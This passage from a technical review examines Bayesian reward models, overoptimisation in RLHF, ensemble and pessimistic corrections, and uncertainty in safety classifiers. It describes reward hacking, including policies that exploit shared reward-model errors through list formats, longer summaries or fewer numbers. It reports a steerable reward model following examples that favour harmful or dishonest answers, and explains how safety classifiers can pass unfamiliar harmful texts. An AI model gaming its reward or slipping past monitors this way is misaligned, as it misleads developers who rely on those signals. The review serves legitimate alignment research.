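BNRM changes the form of the reward, adds a prior, trains with noise and allows averaging. Duan and colleagues vary only the strength of the prior separately, but some conclusions still follow from the mathematics and their training details.

Averaging over the approximate posterior is unlikely to explain the accuracy. The approximation treats θ and Φ as independent, so the mean reward is Σ E[θₖ]E[Φₖ]. A single network with the mean factors and mean weights would give the same reward and so rank every pair the same way.

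The prior term is also a doubtful explanation. Duan and colleagues describe it as enforcing sparsity, and a MAP fit with this prior would add a penalty of θₖ for each factor, as in the lasso. But the variational objective penalises the KL divergence from each factor's distribution to the prior. For a Weibull distribution with shape 1 and scale s, this divergence is s − 1 − log s, which is 0 at s = 1, 1.4 at s = 0.1 and 3.6 at s = 0.01. The prior term therefore pulls each factor's scale towards 1, not 0, and exact zeros have to come from the ReLU.

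The prior on θ also has little weight. The printed algorithm averages the preference loss over comparisons, so ordinary variational inference would give the KL term for Φ a weight of 1/40,000, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, because all comparisons share Φ. The KL term for θ would have a weight of 1 if it is counted once per comparison, because each comparison has its own θ. With η = 10⁻⁵, the prior on Φ has a reasonable influence and the prior on θ has almost none. When Duan and colleagues reduced η tenfold, the RewardBench score was 72.7%, compared with 72.5% in the main table.

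The remaining possible explanations are the non-negative structure, the noise in training and the optimiser's settings. Duan and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for BNRM and 1 × 10⁻⁵ for the baselines. The lower rate may have kept the baselines closer to their pretrained weights, as a narrower prior would. This could matter most with 1,000 comparisons, where two passes in batches of 24 allow only about 80 updates. It could also help to explain why BNRM passed 71.75% held-out accuracy after a quarter of an epoch, a level the baselines had difficulty reaching after one and a half. Training a plain Bradley-Terry model at the higher rate would show whether the learning rate contributed to the difference.

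The baseline scores are also open to doubt. For Gemma 2B, the held-out, HHH and MT-Bench figures for plain Bradley-Terry, label smoothing, margins, the ensemble and GRM are identical to those of Yang and colleagues, which suggests that Duan and colleagues reused them without retraining the models. In the noise test with 400,000 comparisons, GRM scored 75.3% with a quarter of its labels flipped, but its score in the main table is 73.2% with clean labels. Flipping labels should not help, so these two figures probably come from different training set-ups, and a retrained GRM might have come closer to BNRM's 77.0% on clean labels. The main table also omits GRM's linear-head version, which reached 69.5% on RewardBench with 40,000 comparisons.

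Duan and colleagues also trained chat models against a larger BNRM. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the quiz benchmark TriviaQA rose from 32.6% to 72.0%, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 72.3% to 70.7%. The TriviaQA gain seems more likely to come from a change in how the model phrases its answers than from new knowledge. Two experts compared answers to 50 prompts and on average preferred the tuned model in 51% of cases and the original in 31%. In best-of-n tests on the Gemma models, the gold reward kept rising with BNRM but worsened with plain Bradley-Terry.

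### Preferences learned from examples in the prompt

Bayesian methods can also let a reward model adapt to a new user or task without retraining. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) give the model several example comparisons, followed by the response to score. The examples show which standard to apply, such as helpfulness or caution.

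The network returns a utility u and a confidence score for each response. The difference in utilities gives the usual Bradley-Terry probability that A wins, μ = σ(u_A − u_B), and the two confidence scores combine into a positive number τ. The probability that A wins is then given a Beta distribution with parameters μτ and (1 − μ)τ, which has mean μ and narrows as τ grows. The loss is the expected log loss under this distribution plus λ times its KL divergence from a uniform prior. In the main version, λ is a constant divided by the number of examples.

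Hong and colleagues prove that when A wins a comparison, the loss is smallest at τ = 2 + 1/λ and μ = (1 + λ)/(1 + 2λ). With λ = 1, these values give the exact posterior after one pick of A under a uniform prior, with mean 2/3. With λ = 0.1, the mean is 0.92, as if judges had picked A ten times. The mean stays below 1 for any positive λ, so the penalty keeps the score difference finite.

The same argument extends to mixed labels. If judges pick A with frequency p, the best μ is (p + λ)/(1 + 2λ), the value that label smoothing gives with ε = λ/(1 + 2λ). The best τ is still 2 + 1/λ, whatever the responses are. The optimal confidence therefore depends only on the number of examples and the chosen λ, so it cannot identify an unfamiliar comparison.

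The experiments support the view that the benefit comes from the KL penalty. Hong and colleagues reversed a share of the examples and measured the share of new pairs on which the model followed the reversed standard. With 32 examples from a safety dataset, the average gap between the two shares was 0.26 for a Bradley-Terry model trained with examples, 0.25 for the Beta version without the KL term, 0.14 with a fixed KL weight and 0.10 with a KL weight that shrinks as examples are added. The experiments did not include label smoothing, the natural comparison.

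This gap differs from calibration in the usual sense. If random label noise reverses 30% of the examples, a sensible model would keep the majority's ranking on every pair and state a confidence of about 70%. That model would score badly here, because the measure gives better scores to models that follow the minority standard on 30% of pairs.

On RM-Bench, the adaptive model's accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. A conventional Bradley-Terry model scored 70.2% without examples. The gap of 0.6 points is smaller than the standard deviation of 1.0 across four random selections of examples. Giving the conventional model the same 64 examples lowered its accuracy to 67.8%, but it had not been trained to use them. Refitting its last layer on the 64 comparisons would have been a fairer test. The adaptive model's clearest advantage is its flexibility. When the examples favoured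 harmful or dishonest answers, it followed this reversed standard with up to 89% accuracy, which a fixed model cannot do.

### Choosing which comparisons to label

The methods so far take the labels as given. Unlike a single fit, a posterior can also indicate which new labels would be most useful. In the earlier example with two perfectly matched features, a single label for a comparison with z = (1, −1) cuts the variance of its log-odds from 2 to about 1.3, which no number of comparisons with z = (1, 1) could do. Choosing comparisons with high log-odds variance therefore focuses labelling on the directions that the existing data don't constrain.

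*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) uses a last-layer Laplace approximation to choose which responses to compare. The language model generates several responses to each prompt. The program draws one set of last-layer weights from the posterior and selects the response that scores highest with those weights. It then chooses a second response by combining two scores, one favouring strong responses and the other favouring pairs whose outcome is most uncertain. A coefficient α sets the balance, with α = 1 using only strength and α = 0 only uncertainty.

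The experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and another reward model in place of human judges. With 1,400 comparisons and three runs, test accuracy was 59.7% for the best α and 56.1% for randomly chosen pairs. With 3,500 comparisons and one run, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%.

These gains are uncertain. The tests used 500 and 1,000 comparisons, so each accuracy has a sampling error of about 2 points. The headline figures are also for the best of five values of α. Random selection did worse with 3,500 comparisons than with 1,400, which suggests considerable variation between runs.

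α = 1, which ignores uncertainty when choosing the rival, performed best in the larger experiment, while α = 0 reached 58.7%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from comparing good responses with each other. Cercola and colleagues compared their method only with random selection, and not with picking the two highest-scoring responses under the MAP fit, which would need no posterior.

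## Choosing and training responses against an uncertain reward

A reward model that is highly accurate on ordinary comparisons can still be unsafe to optimise against, because best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning also favour responses that the model overrates.

### The optimiser's curse

The top score is too high on average even if the reward model has no bias. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed this for decision analysis, but the argument applies to any choice between estimates. Suppose n responses have true rewards μ₁, …, μₙ, and the reward model's estimates v₁, …, vₙ are each correct on average. Let k be the response with the highest estimate and m the one with the highest true reward. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof. Since v_k ≥ v_m and μ_k ≤ μ_m,

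μ_k − v_k ≤ μ_m − v_m.

The right-hand side is zero on average, because the estimates do not affect which response is truly best. The chosen response is therefore worse than its estimate on average, unless it is always the truly best one.

The effect grows with the number of candidates. If all the responses are equally good and the errors are standard normal, the top estimate exceeds the truth by 0.85 on average with three candidates, 1.77 with 16 and 3.24 with 1,000. Real differences in quality reduce the effect. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler first reported an average excess of 0.22, then corrected it to 0.54 (2007) to fix an error in their simulation.

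The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the curse makes the forecast over-optimistic but does not imply a bad decision. If the errors are equally large for all responses, the response with the highest estimate is usually the best guess. Unequal errors are more harmful. Suppose 16 responses are equally good, but the error has a standard deviation of 3 for one unfamiliar response and 1 for the rest. The unfamiliar response then gets the highest estimate about 28% of the time, instead of the 6% expected with equal errors.

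### What the right prior repairs

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to replace each estimate with the posterior mean of the true reward. The data determine the choice k, so given the data, the expected true reward of the chosen response is its posterior mean, which the chooser already had. If the prior and likelihood are correct, the average surprise is therefore zero for any number of candidates. The same reasoning shows that no other way of choosing from the same data gives a higher true reward on average than picking the response with the highest posterior mean.

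Adding candidates can only raise the highest posterior mean, so the true reward of the selected response should also rise on average. If the gold reward instead falls as the number of candidates n grows, as it does in overoptimisation, that is evidence that the proxy's scores are not posterior means under a correct model.

A penalised fit can give these posterior means without averaging. Suppose the labels are numerical ratings yᵢ = w·φᵢ plus Gaussian noise with variance s², and each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance τ². The MAP estimate is a ridge fit, which minimises Σ(yᵢ − w·φᵢ)² + (s²/τ²)‖w‖². Because the noise and the prior are both Gaussian, the posterior is too, so its peak, the MAP estimate, is also its mean. The reward is linear in w, so the posterior mean reward of any response is its score under the ridge fit.

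For example, if each of 16 responses has its own feature and one rating, with s² = τ² = 1, the top rating averages 2.50, while the true reward of that response averages 1.25. Ridge regression halves every rating, so its estimate for the top response is correct on average. It can also change which response is chosen. If response A has four ratings averaging 1.5 and response B has a single rating of 2.2, their ridge scores are 1.2 and 1.1. A ranks first because it has more ratings, even without an explicit penalty for uncertainty.

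The protection depends on the prior. If the developer assumes τ² = 4 when the true variance is 1, the ridge fit multiplies each rating by 0.8 and predicts 2.00 for the top response, which is 0.75 too high. Averaging over the posterior gives the same prediction. In *Selective Inference*, García Rasines describes the traditional view that Bayesian methods are immune to selection, but cautions that the matter is not clear-cut. In this example, they lose this immunity when the assumed prior differs from the actual distribution of rewards.

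The ridge estimate equals the posterior mean exactly only for linear models with Gaussian noise. Reward models are fitted to comparisons, which can produce a skewed posterior. In the earlier example of three picks of A, with a prior standard deviation of 3, the penalised (MAP) estimate of the difference was 2.35, which is more conservative than the posterior mean of 3.0.

### The Laplace reward model

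Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, tested what a posterior adds when an optimiser uses the reward. (This is a different group from the one that penalised changes to the hidden states.) They trained a reward model with low-rank adapters in the ordinary way, then applied the Laplace approximation to the adapter weights. For each prompt x and response y, this gives

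r(x, y) ~ N(r_MAP(x, y), Λ(x, y)), with Λ = gᵀΣg,

where Σ is the approximate posterior covariance of the adapter weights and g is the gradient of the reward with respect to them. The method treats the reward as linear in the weights near the fit, so averaging alone again leaves the best-of-n choice unchanged, and any gain has to come from using Λ.

The paper tests two adjusted rewards, r_MAP − k√Λ and r_MAP − kΛ, where k sets the strength of the penalty. It swaps their subscripts, so the reward marked "var" subtracts the standard deviation and the one marked "std" subtracts the variance.

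The two penalties can rank responses differently. Suppose response A has a mean reward of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while response B has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. With k = 0.5, subtracting k times the standard deviation gives 1.75 for A and 2.0 for B, so B ranks higher. Subtracting k times the variance instead gives 1.875 for A and 1.0 for B, so A ranks higher.

The undetermined zero point of the rewards, an uncertain offset that all responses to a prompt may share, also affects the standard deviation and variance penalties differently. If this offset is independent of everything else and has variance 9, the standard deviations of A and B become 3.04 and 3.61. With the standard deviation penalty and k = 1, A scores 1.5 and B scores 1.0 without the offset, but A scores −1.04 and B scores −0.61 with it, so the preferred response changes from A to B. The variance penalty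 subtracts the same extra amount from both responses, so its ranking does not change.

The experiment followed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on human preferences served as the gold reward model. It labelled pairs of responses, and a 70-million-parameter Pythia model trained on these labels was the proxy. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model generated the responses, 12,500 for each of 1,000 prompts.

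The gold reward for any smaller n can be computed from these samples without generating new text. Of a prompt's N responses, the one with the i-th lowest proxy reward ranks highest in a fraction C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n) of all subsets of size n, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting the gold rewards by these fractions gives the exact average over subsets. At n = 12,500, where the KL bound is about 8.4, only each prompt's top response by proxy reward has nonzero weight.

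With the ordinary reward model, the gold reward began to fall at large n. Both penalties reduced this overoptimisation and performed similarly, though the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better, especially at small n. An ensemble of ordinary reward models clearly beat a single one, and adding the Laplace penalty to the ensemble improved it further. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues plot these results for several values of k but give no rule for choosing k when no gold model is available. They also claim a gain in reinforcement learning in their conclusion, but all the optimisation results they report are for best-of-n sampling.

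For a single reward model, this comparison isolates the effect of using uncertainty, because the penalised and unpenalised versions share the same fit and the same mean. If the posterior were correct, penalising uncertain responses would reduce the average true reward. The penalty increased the gold reward, so the proxy had probably been overrating the uncertain responses that best-of-n selected.

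The combination with ensembles makes the questionable assumption that the members' errors are independent, so the variance of the mean of n rewards is the sum of their Laplace variances divided by n². This leaves out disagreement between the members' fitted rewards. If two members give a response rewards of 0 and 6, each with a variance of 0.25, the formula gives a mean of 3 and a variance of 0.125. Treating the two members as equally plausible alternatives would instead give a variance of 9.25.

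### One posterior, two opposite corrections

The obvious Bayesian argument for the penalty actually supports a bonus. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) starts from the usual objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is the expected reward of the policy (the language model in training) minus β times its KL divergence from a reference policy. The coefficient β has the same role as τ in direct preference optimisation, so for a known reward r the best policy again gives response y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r/β).

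To introduce uncertainty, they imagine a yes-or-no variable, "this response is optimal", whose probability given the reward is exp(r/β), with rewards shifted so that the maximum is 0. Averaging over the posterior for r replaces exp(r/β) with its expectation. The reward that would produce the same policy is therefore

r_opt = β log E[exp(r/β)].

If r is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the expectation is exp(μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), so

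r_opt = μ + σ²/(2β).

Hahami and colleagues derive a pessimistic reward from the same posterior p by adding an adversary. The adversary replaces p with a distribution Q that gives low rewards, but pays β times the KL divergence from Q to p:

r_rob = minimum over Q of E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p).

The best Q is proportional to p(r) exp(−r/β). For a Gaussian posterior, this shifts the mean down by σ²/β and leaves the variance unchanged. The KL divergence is then σ²/(2β²), so the adversary pays σ²/(2β), and the total is

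r_rob = μ − σ²/(2β).

The table shows both corrections applied to responses A and B from the example above, with β = 1. The values in the last column hold if these are the only two responses and they are equally likely under the reference policy.

| Effective reward | A (mean 2, s.d. 0.5) | B (mean 3, s.d. 2) | Policy's probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged over the posterior, μ + σ²/2β | 2.125 | 5.0 | 0.95 |
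| Mean, μ | 2 | 3 | 0.73 |
| Against an adversary, μ − σ²/2β | 1.875 | 1.0 | 0.29 |

The middle row also has a Bayesian derivation. For a fixed policy, the objective is linear in the reward, so its expectation over the posterior depends only on μ, and maximising that expectation means ignoring σ². The first row has a bonus because the optimality variable makes the formula average exp(r/β), which becomes very large in the cases where B is excellent.

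All three rows use the same prior, labels and posterior, so pessimism does not follow from Bayes' rule but is a decision rule that the developer adds. It makes sense for someone who distrusts the posterior or thinks a bad response does more harm than a good one does good.

Hahami and colleagues recommend the coefficient 1/(2β) as a principled default in place of a tuned penalty. It becomes extreme when β is small. At β = 0.01, a standard deviation of 0.5 would lower a response's reward by 12.5 points. They set the adversary's coefficient equal to the policy's for simplicity but acknowledge that the two need not be equal, so a developer may still have to choose the penalty's strength.

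### Ensembles and the errors their members share

Ensembles were the first widely tested way to estimate this uncertainty. After Gao and colleagues had measured overoptimisation with single reward models, Coste and colleagues (2024) trained several proxy reward models on gold labels and compared three ways to combine their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. According to Hahami and colleagues, the pessimistic versions reduced reward hacking, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward model.

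Each rule is a special or approximate case of the adversarial formula. The formula approaches the mean as β grows and the lowest score as β approaches zero, and a Gaussian approximation to it gives the variance penalty. Suppose four members give a response a reward of 3 and the fifth gives it −1. The mean is 2.2 and the sample variance is 3.2. At β = 1, the exact formula gives 0.54 and the variance penalty gives 0.60. At β = 0.1, the exact formula gives −0.84, but the variance penalty gives −13.8, far below the lowest member's reward of −1. With five members, the estimated variance also has a typical relative error of about 71%, even if the rewards are Gaussian.

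Eisenstein and colleagues reached less favourable conclusions about ensembles, using human labels for two of their three tasks. They compared ensembles of five separately pretrained reward models with ensembles of five that differed only in fine-tuning. In best-of-n tests on summaries, using 3-billion-parameter reward models, responses chosen by the mean score of five separately pretrained models won 90% of comparisons with the original policy. The win rate was 87.3% for five models with shared pretraining and averaged 85.3% for a single model.

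How the scores were combined generally made little difference, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it. The more conservative rules did slightly better only for smaller models on summaries. Most of the improvement therefore came from averaging models with different features, and subtracting the standard deviation added little.

Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further from their starting points. Training against a single reward model often lowered the score from a larger evaluator while the training objective kept improving. This also happened in many runs with ensembles whose members shared pretraining. When the members were pretrained separately, it happened only with the smallest models.

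Even in ensembles of separately pretrained reward models, the members learned to reward some of the same superficial features. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses had a list format. After training against the ensemble, roughly 50% of the policy's responses did. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest sequence of characters they shared with the source. A policy trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which gave it fewer opportunities to make errors.

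Averaging the members of an ensemble reduces only the errors they don't share. Suppose 16 responses are equally good, and each member's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent part, both with variance 1. Choosing the response that one member scores highest overstates its reward by 2.50 on average. Using the mean of five members reduces this to 1.93, but it stays above 1.77 however many members are averaged. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement doesn't correct the shared error, because that error doesn't make the members disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation moves responses into regions where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way.

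Shared errors also distort evaluation. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that if a developer chooses a response with one estimate and values it with a second, independent one, the valuation is unbiased. A second reward model with the same pretraining or the same labels is not independent. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when they used a prompted language model that had not seen the preference data as the judge than when they used the evaluator trained on those data.

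Weight averaging is similar to ensembling but takes less compute. Ramé and colleagues (2024) average the weights of several fine-tuned reward models into a single network. If the models differ only in a linear last layer, this is identical to averaging their rewards. If earlier layers also differ, the two methods give different results, and weight averaging generally works only for models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. This excludes the separately pretrained models that helped most in Eisenstein's tests. Weight averaging also doesn't measure disagreement between the models, so a developer who wants a pessimistic reward estimate needs another way to estimate uncertainty.

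### Worst-case rewards without a posterior

A developer can also be pessimistic without stating a prior. In pessimistic maximum likelihood, which Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proposed in 2023, the developer fits the weights ŵ as usual and constructs a confidence region around them. The developer then finds each policy's lowest average reward over the weights in that region, and chooses the policy for which this value is highest.

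With a linear reward, a natural region is the ellipsoid (w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ) ≤ ε², where H is the curvature of the negative log-likelihood. If φ is the difference between the average features of the policy's responses and those of a baseline, the lowest reward difference over the region is

ŵ·φ − ε√(φᵀH⁻¹φ).

This is the same formula as the mean minus k standard deviations under a Laplace approximation with a very wide prior, if k = ε. Measuring features against a baseline also removes any offset that all responses share.

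The interpretation is different, however, because if the region contains the true weights, the worst-case reward is a valid lower bound for every policy at once, including whichever one an optimiser finds. This protects against selection without assuming a distribution of true rewards, but it requires a larger ε. Under a Gaussian approximation, 95% confidence needs an ε of about 1.6 for one direction fixed in advance, whereas covering all directions at once needs 3.3 with five features and about 65 with 4,096. A smaller ε chosen because it works well in tests does not provide this guarantee.

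The method does not avoid priors entirely either. In a direction that no comparison has tested, H is zero and the worst-case reward is minus infinity. Adding a ridge term makes this reward finite, but the amount of pessimism in that direction then depends on the ridge strength. Eisenstein and colleagues also point out that such regions account for the finite number of comparisons but not for uncertainty about the features learned in pretraining.

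### Sign robustness and recent reinforcement-learning tests

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms use only the differences between rewards for the same prompt. The policy generates K responses, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. The update raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers that of the others. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the damage comes from advantages with the wrong sign.

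Their method, SignCert-PO, asks how far the weights of the reward model's last layer would have to move to reverse the sign. If response j has features h_j and advantage A_j, and h̄ is the group's average feature vector, this distance is

Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖.

This holds because changing the weights by δ changes the advantage by δ·(h_j − h̄), which, for a given length of δ, is largest when δ points along h_j − h̄. The method then multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j, which gives its worst case over weight changes of length at most ε. It sets ε so that a chosen share of responses, between 10% and 50% in the tests, has Δ_j below ε, and the advantages of these responses change sign.

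For example, if ε = 0.25, a response with advantage 1 and feature distance 2 has Δ = 0.5, and its advantage shrinks to 0.5. A response with advantage 2 and feature distance 10 has Δ = 0.2, and its advantage becomes −0.5, so the update discourages it. The method counters high scores for unusual responses in this way.

The rule differs from pessimism because it also applies to negative advantages. A response with advantage −0.2 and feature distance 2 ends up with an advantage of +0.3, so the policy becomes more likely to produce it even though the reward model scored it below the baseline. A pessimistic rule would lower the response's reward further.

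Ono and colleagues also work out the effect of using a Bayesian last layer. With a Laplace posterior centred on the fitted weights, the posterior mean of each advantage is the ordinary advantage, so using posterior means leaves the update unchanged. The posterior is useful for its standard deviation s_j, which determines the probability that the advantage has the wrong sign, Φ(−|A_j|/s_j), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The ratio |A_j|/s_j takes the place of Δ_j.

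The Bayesian version accounts for how well the labels determine each combination of weights. In the earlier example, a hundred comparisons constrained the sum of the weights on accuracy and citations but not their difference, so the posterior standard deviation of the reward is 0.30 for features (1, 1) and 1.41 for (1, −1). SignCert-PO allows the same change in both cases. But it requires only the reward model and the policy's responses, whereas computing the posterior also requires the reward model's training data.

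They tested the method with gold models on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and following instructions (AlpacaFarm). The ensemble baseline used three reward models and penalised their disagreement. BSPO (2025) discourages the policy from leaving the range of behaviour that the training data cover. AdvPO (2024) optimises against a pessimistic reward within a confidence region, much like pessimistic maximum likelihood. The table gives each policy's percentage of wins against a reference answer.

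| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Ordinary update | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble penalty | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
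| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six columns, but some of the margins are small. For Qwen 3B on instructions, the standard deviation across seeds was 3.4 points, more than SignCert-PO's lead over AdvPO or the untrained policy. In the sixth column, summaries with Qwen 1.5B, BSPO led by 12 points.

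With Pythia 1B on summaries, training with the ensemble penalty produced a policy that did worse than the original. The ensemble's three members were smaller than the single reward model used by most other methods, but three full-sized members did no better, at 5.9%. With Qwen 1.5B on instructions, the same type of penalty beat the ordinary update by 11 points. An ensemble penalty that helps on one task can therefore hurt performance on another, even when its developer tunes it.

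Much of SignCert-PO's advantage on Pythia 1B comes from preventing a late collapse. The ordinary update peaked at 55.8% before falling to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1% and finished at 60.0%. Stopping the ordinary update at its peak would have closed most of the gap, but a developer without a gold model would not know when to stop. When the KL coefficient was only 0.001, the gold reward collapsed under both methods, so SignCert-PO does not replace the KL penalty.

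Better information about the new responses helped about as much. Another method retrains the reward model during reinforcement learning, weighting its training data to suit the changing policy. Combined with the ordinary update, this method reached 57.6% in a single run, and adding SignCert-PO raised that to 62.3%. SignCert-PO helped most when the reward model had only one labelled pair per prompt, about 116,000 pairs in all. Above a million pairs, both SignCert-PO and the ordinary update got worse, and Ono and colleagues report that the reward model was overfitting.

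The optimiser's curse affects these win rates too, because Ono and colleagues chose each method's settings by its gold win rate on the evaluation prompts. If six equally good settings had win rates that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would be inflated by about 2.5 points on average. That is comparable to the leads of 1 to 3 points on the larger models, but too small to explain the lead on Pythia 1B. The Pythia 1B lead also held under an independent judge, with win rates of 43.7% for SignCert-PO and 25.1% for AdvPO.

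## Safety classifiers: thresholds, calibration and unfamiliar text

A reward model only has to rank responses to the same prompt, but a safety classifier's probability determines whether a system blocks a text, passes it or sends it to a person. The value of that probability therefore matters as well as how it ranks texts, so averaging can change the outcome more than it could in best-of-n sampling.

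Some of the classifiers in use are small pretrained networks, such as BERT, that developers fine-tune on labelled texts. A guard model is a larger language model trained to answer whether a prompt or response is safe. Its probability of harm comes from the scores z that it gives to the two possible answers:

P(unsafe) = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_safe) + e^(z_unsafe)) = σ(z_unsafe − z_safe).

A linear probe takes less compute because it is a logistic regression on activations that a language model already computes while processing a text. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, trains probes in the usual way, by standardising each activation and fitting the weights with a ridge penalty.

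### A threshold of 0.9

Suppose one text in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of harmful texts while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 texts, it flags 90 harmful and 999 harmless ones, so about 92% of the flagged texts are harmless. Developers therefore tend to set high thresholds.

A classifier's probabilities also need correcting when harmful texts are more common in its training data than in real traffic. If half the training texts were harmful but only 1 in 1,000 real texts is, a text given a 90% probability of harm has a real probability of only 0.9%. Subtracting log 999, or about 6.9, from the log-odds corrects this, provided that nothing else about the texts has changed. The probabilities below already include this correction.

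The table shows two texts and a threshold of 0.9. The averaged probabilities come from MacKay's formula.

| Text | Mean of log-odds | Variance | MAP probability | Averaged probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 3 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Unfamiliar | 4 | 20 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

The MAP fit flags both texts, but averaging misses the unfamiliar one. A Gaussian average centred on the MAP estimate only moves probabilities towards one half, so at any threshold above one half it can remove flags but never add them.

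Removing the flag may still be the right decision. A threshold of 0.9 minimises expected loss if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss. If a miss has a loss of 1, flagging the unfamiliar text has an expected loss of 0.21 × 9, or about 1.9, while passing it has an expected loss of 0.79. But the text is probably harmful, and the classifier passes it because little of its training data resembles it.

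If the system can also send a text to a reviewer at a loss of 0.6, review has the lowest expected loss for any probability between 0.60 and 0.93. With averaging, the system sends the unfamiliar text to the reviewer and still flags the familiar one. With the MAP fit, it flags both without review. Averaging therefore helps here only if the system has a rule for uncertain cases, because otherwise it replaces a possible false alarm with a possible miss.

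### Toxic comments

Seligmann and colleagues give the most detailed comparison on text moderation, using the CivilComments data from the WILDS benchmark. They fine-tuned DistilBERT for three passes with five random seeds, and built each ensemble from four of the five networks. The Bayesian methods averaged over ten draws of the weights.

The table gives their results for all comments and for the group of comments on which each method was least accurate. Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points.

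| Method | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Worst-group overconfidence | Worst-group log loss | Overall accuracy (%) | Overall log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP fit | 42.0 | 35.3 | 1.46 | 91.6 | 0.21 |
| Deep ensemble | 41.9 | 34.9 | 1.42 | 91.6 | 0.20 |
| Dropout at prediction time | 32.6 | 41.7 | 1.39 | 91.8 | 0.20 |
| SWAG | 44.8 | 18.4 | 0.87 | 87.7 | 0.40 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 42.4 | 34.7 | 1.44 | 91.6 | 0.21 |
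| Last-layer variational inference | 53.7 | 36.1 | 2.19 | 91.8 | 0.33 |
| Ensemble of the previous row | 52.5 | 33.8 | 1.80 | 92.2 | 0.27 |

Last-layer variational inference beat the MAP fit by nearly 12 points in the worst group, well above the uncertainty of 2 to 3 points in each figure. A variational method with a low-rank posterior did equally well, at 54.0%. The deep ensemble and the Laplace approximation hardly differed from the MAP fit. For the Laplace approximation, this is probably because a large training set leaves little variance in the last layer's weights.

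Variational inference improved accuracy but had worse log losses than the MAP fit. Its worst-group loss was 2.19, compared with 1.46 for the MAP fit, and its overall loss was also higher. Both worst-group losses exceeded the 0.69 that a constant forecast of one half would give. The theoretical case for averaging concerns log loss, so it does not predict a gain in accuracy together with a worse log loss. The result fits better with the earlier suspicion that the benefit came from adding noise to the weights during training.

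Accuracy at a single threshold may also be misleading here. A network with 92% accuracy overall but only 42% in one group is probably making the same kind of error throughout that group, such as classifying toxic comments as harmless. If so, a different threshold could raise worst-group accuracy without improving how the network ranks comments. The area under the curve for each group would show whether variational inference had improved the ranking.

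SWAG had the lowest worst-group log loss, but it was overconfident by 18 points in that group and underconfident by 15 points overall. Lowering confidence everywhere by the same amount cannot correct both errors. Dropout did worst. Reducing its rate from 0.2 to 0.01 raised worst-group accuracy from 32.6% to 39.6%, which was still below that of the MAP fit.

### Which texts to send to a moderator

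Human moderators can read only a small share of the comments a classifier processes. In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) compared two rules for choosing which comments moderators review. One rule selects the comments with the highest probability p of toxicity. The other selects those with the highest p(1 − p), where p is closest to one half.

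If the classifier alone has accuracy Acc, moderators review a share α of the comments, and the classifier was wrong on a share RE of those, then a moderator who never errs raises the accuracy to

Acc + α · RE.

If a classifier is 92% accurate and moderators review 10% of the comments, 40% of which it misclassified, correcting those errors raises the total accuracy to 96%. The rule for choosing which comments to review affects only the share of reviewed comments that the classifier got wrong.

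Kivlichan and colleagues trained BERT classifiers on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and tested them on similar comments and on a million comments from news sites. Simulated moderators, who were always right, reviewed between 0.1% and 20% of the comments. For every model and every share of comments reviewed, the classifier and moderators together had a better area under the curve when moderators reviewed the most uncertain comments than when they reviewed the most toxic-looking ones. On the Wikipedia comments, changing the rule for choosing which comments to review helped more than any change to the model.

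This rule needs no posterior, because a single fit also gives p. The table shows what averaging adds on the news comments. The first column is the chance that a toxic comment scores higher than a harmless one. The second is the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well p(1 − p) picks out the classifier's errors.

| Classifier | Ranking of comments | Detection of its own errors |
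|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.780 | 0.358 |
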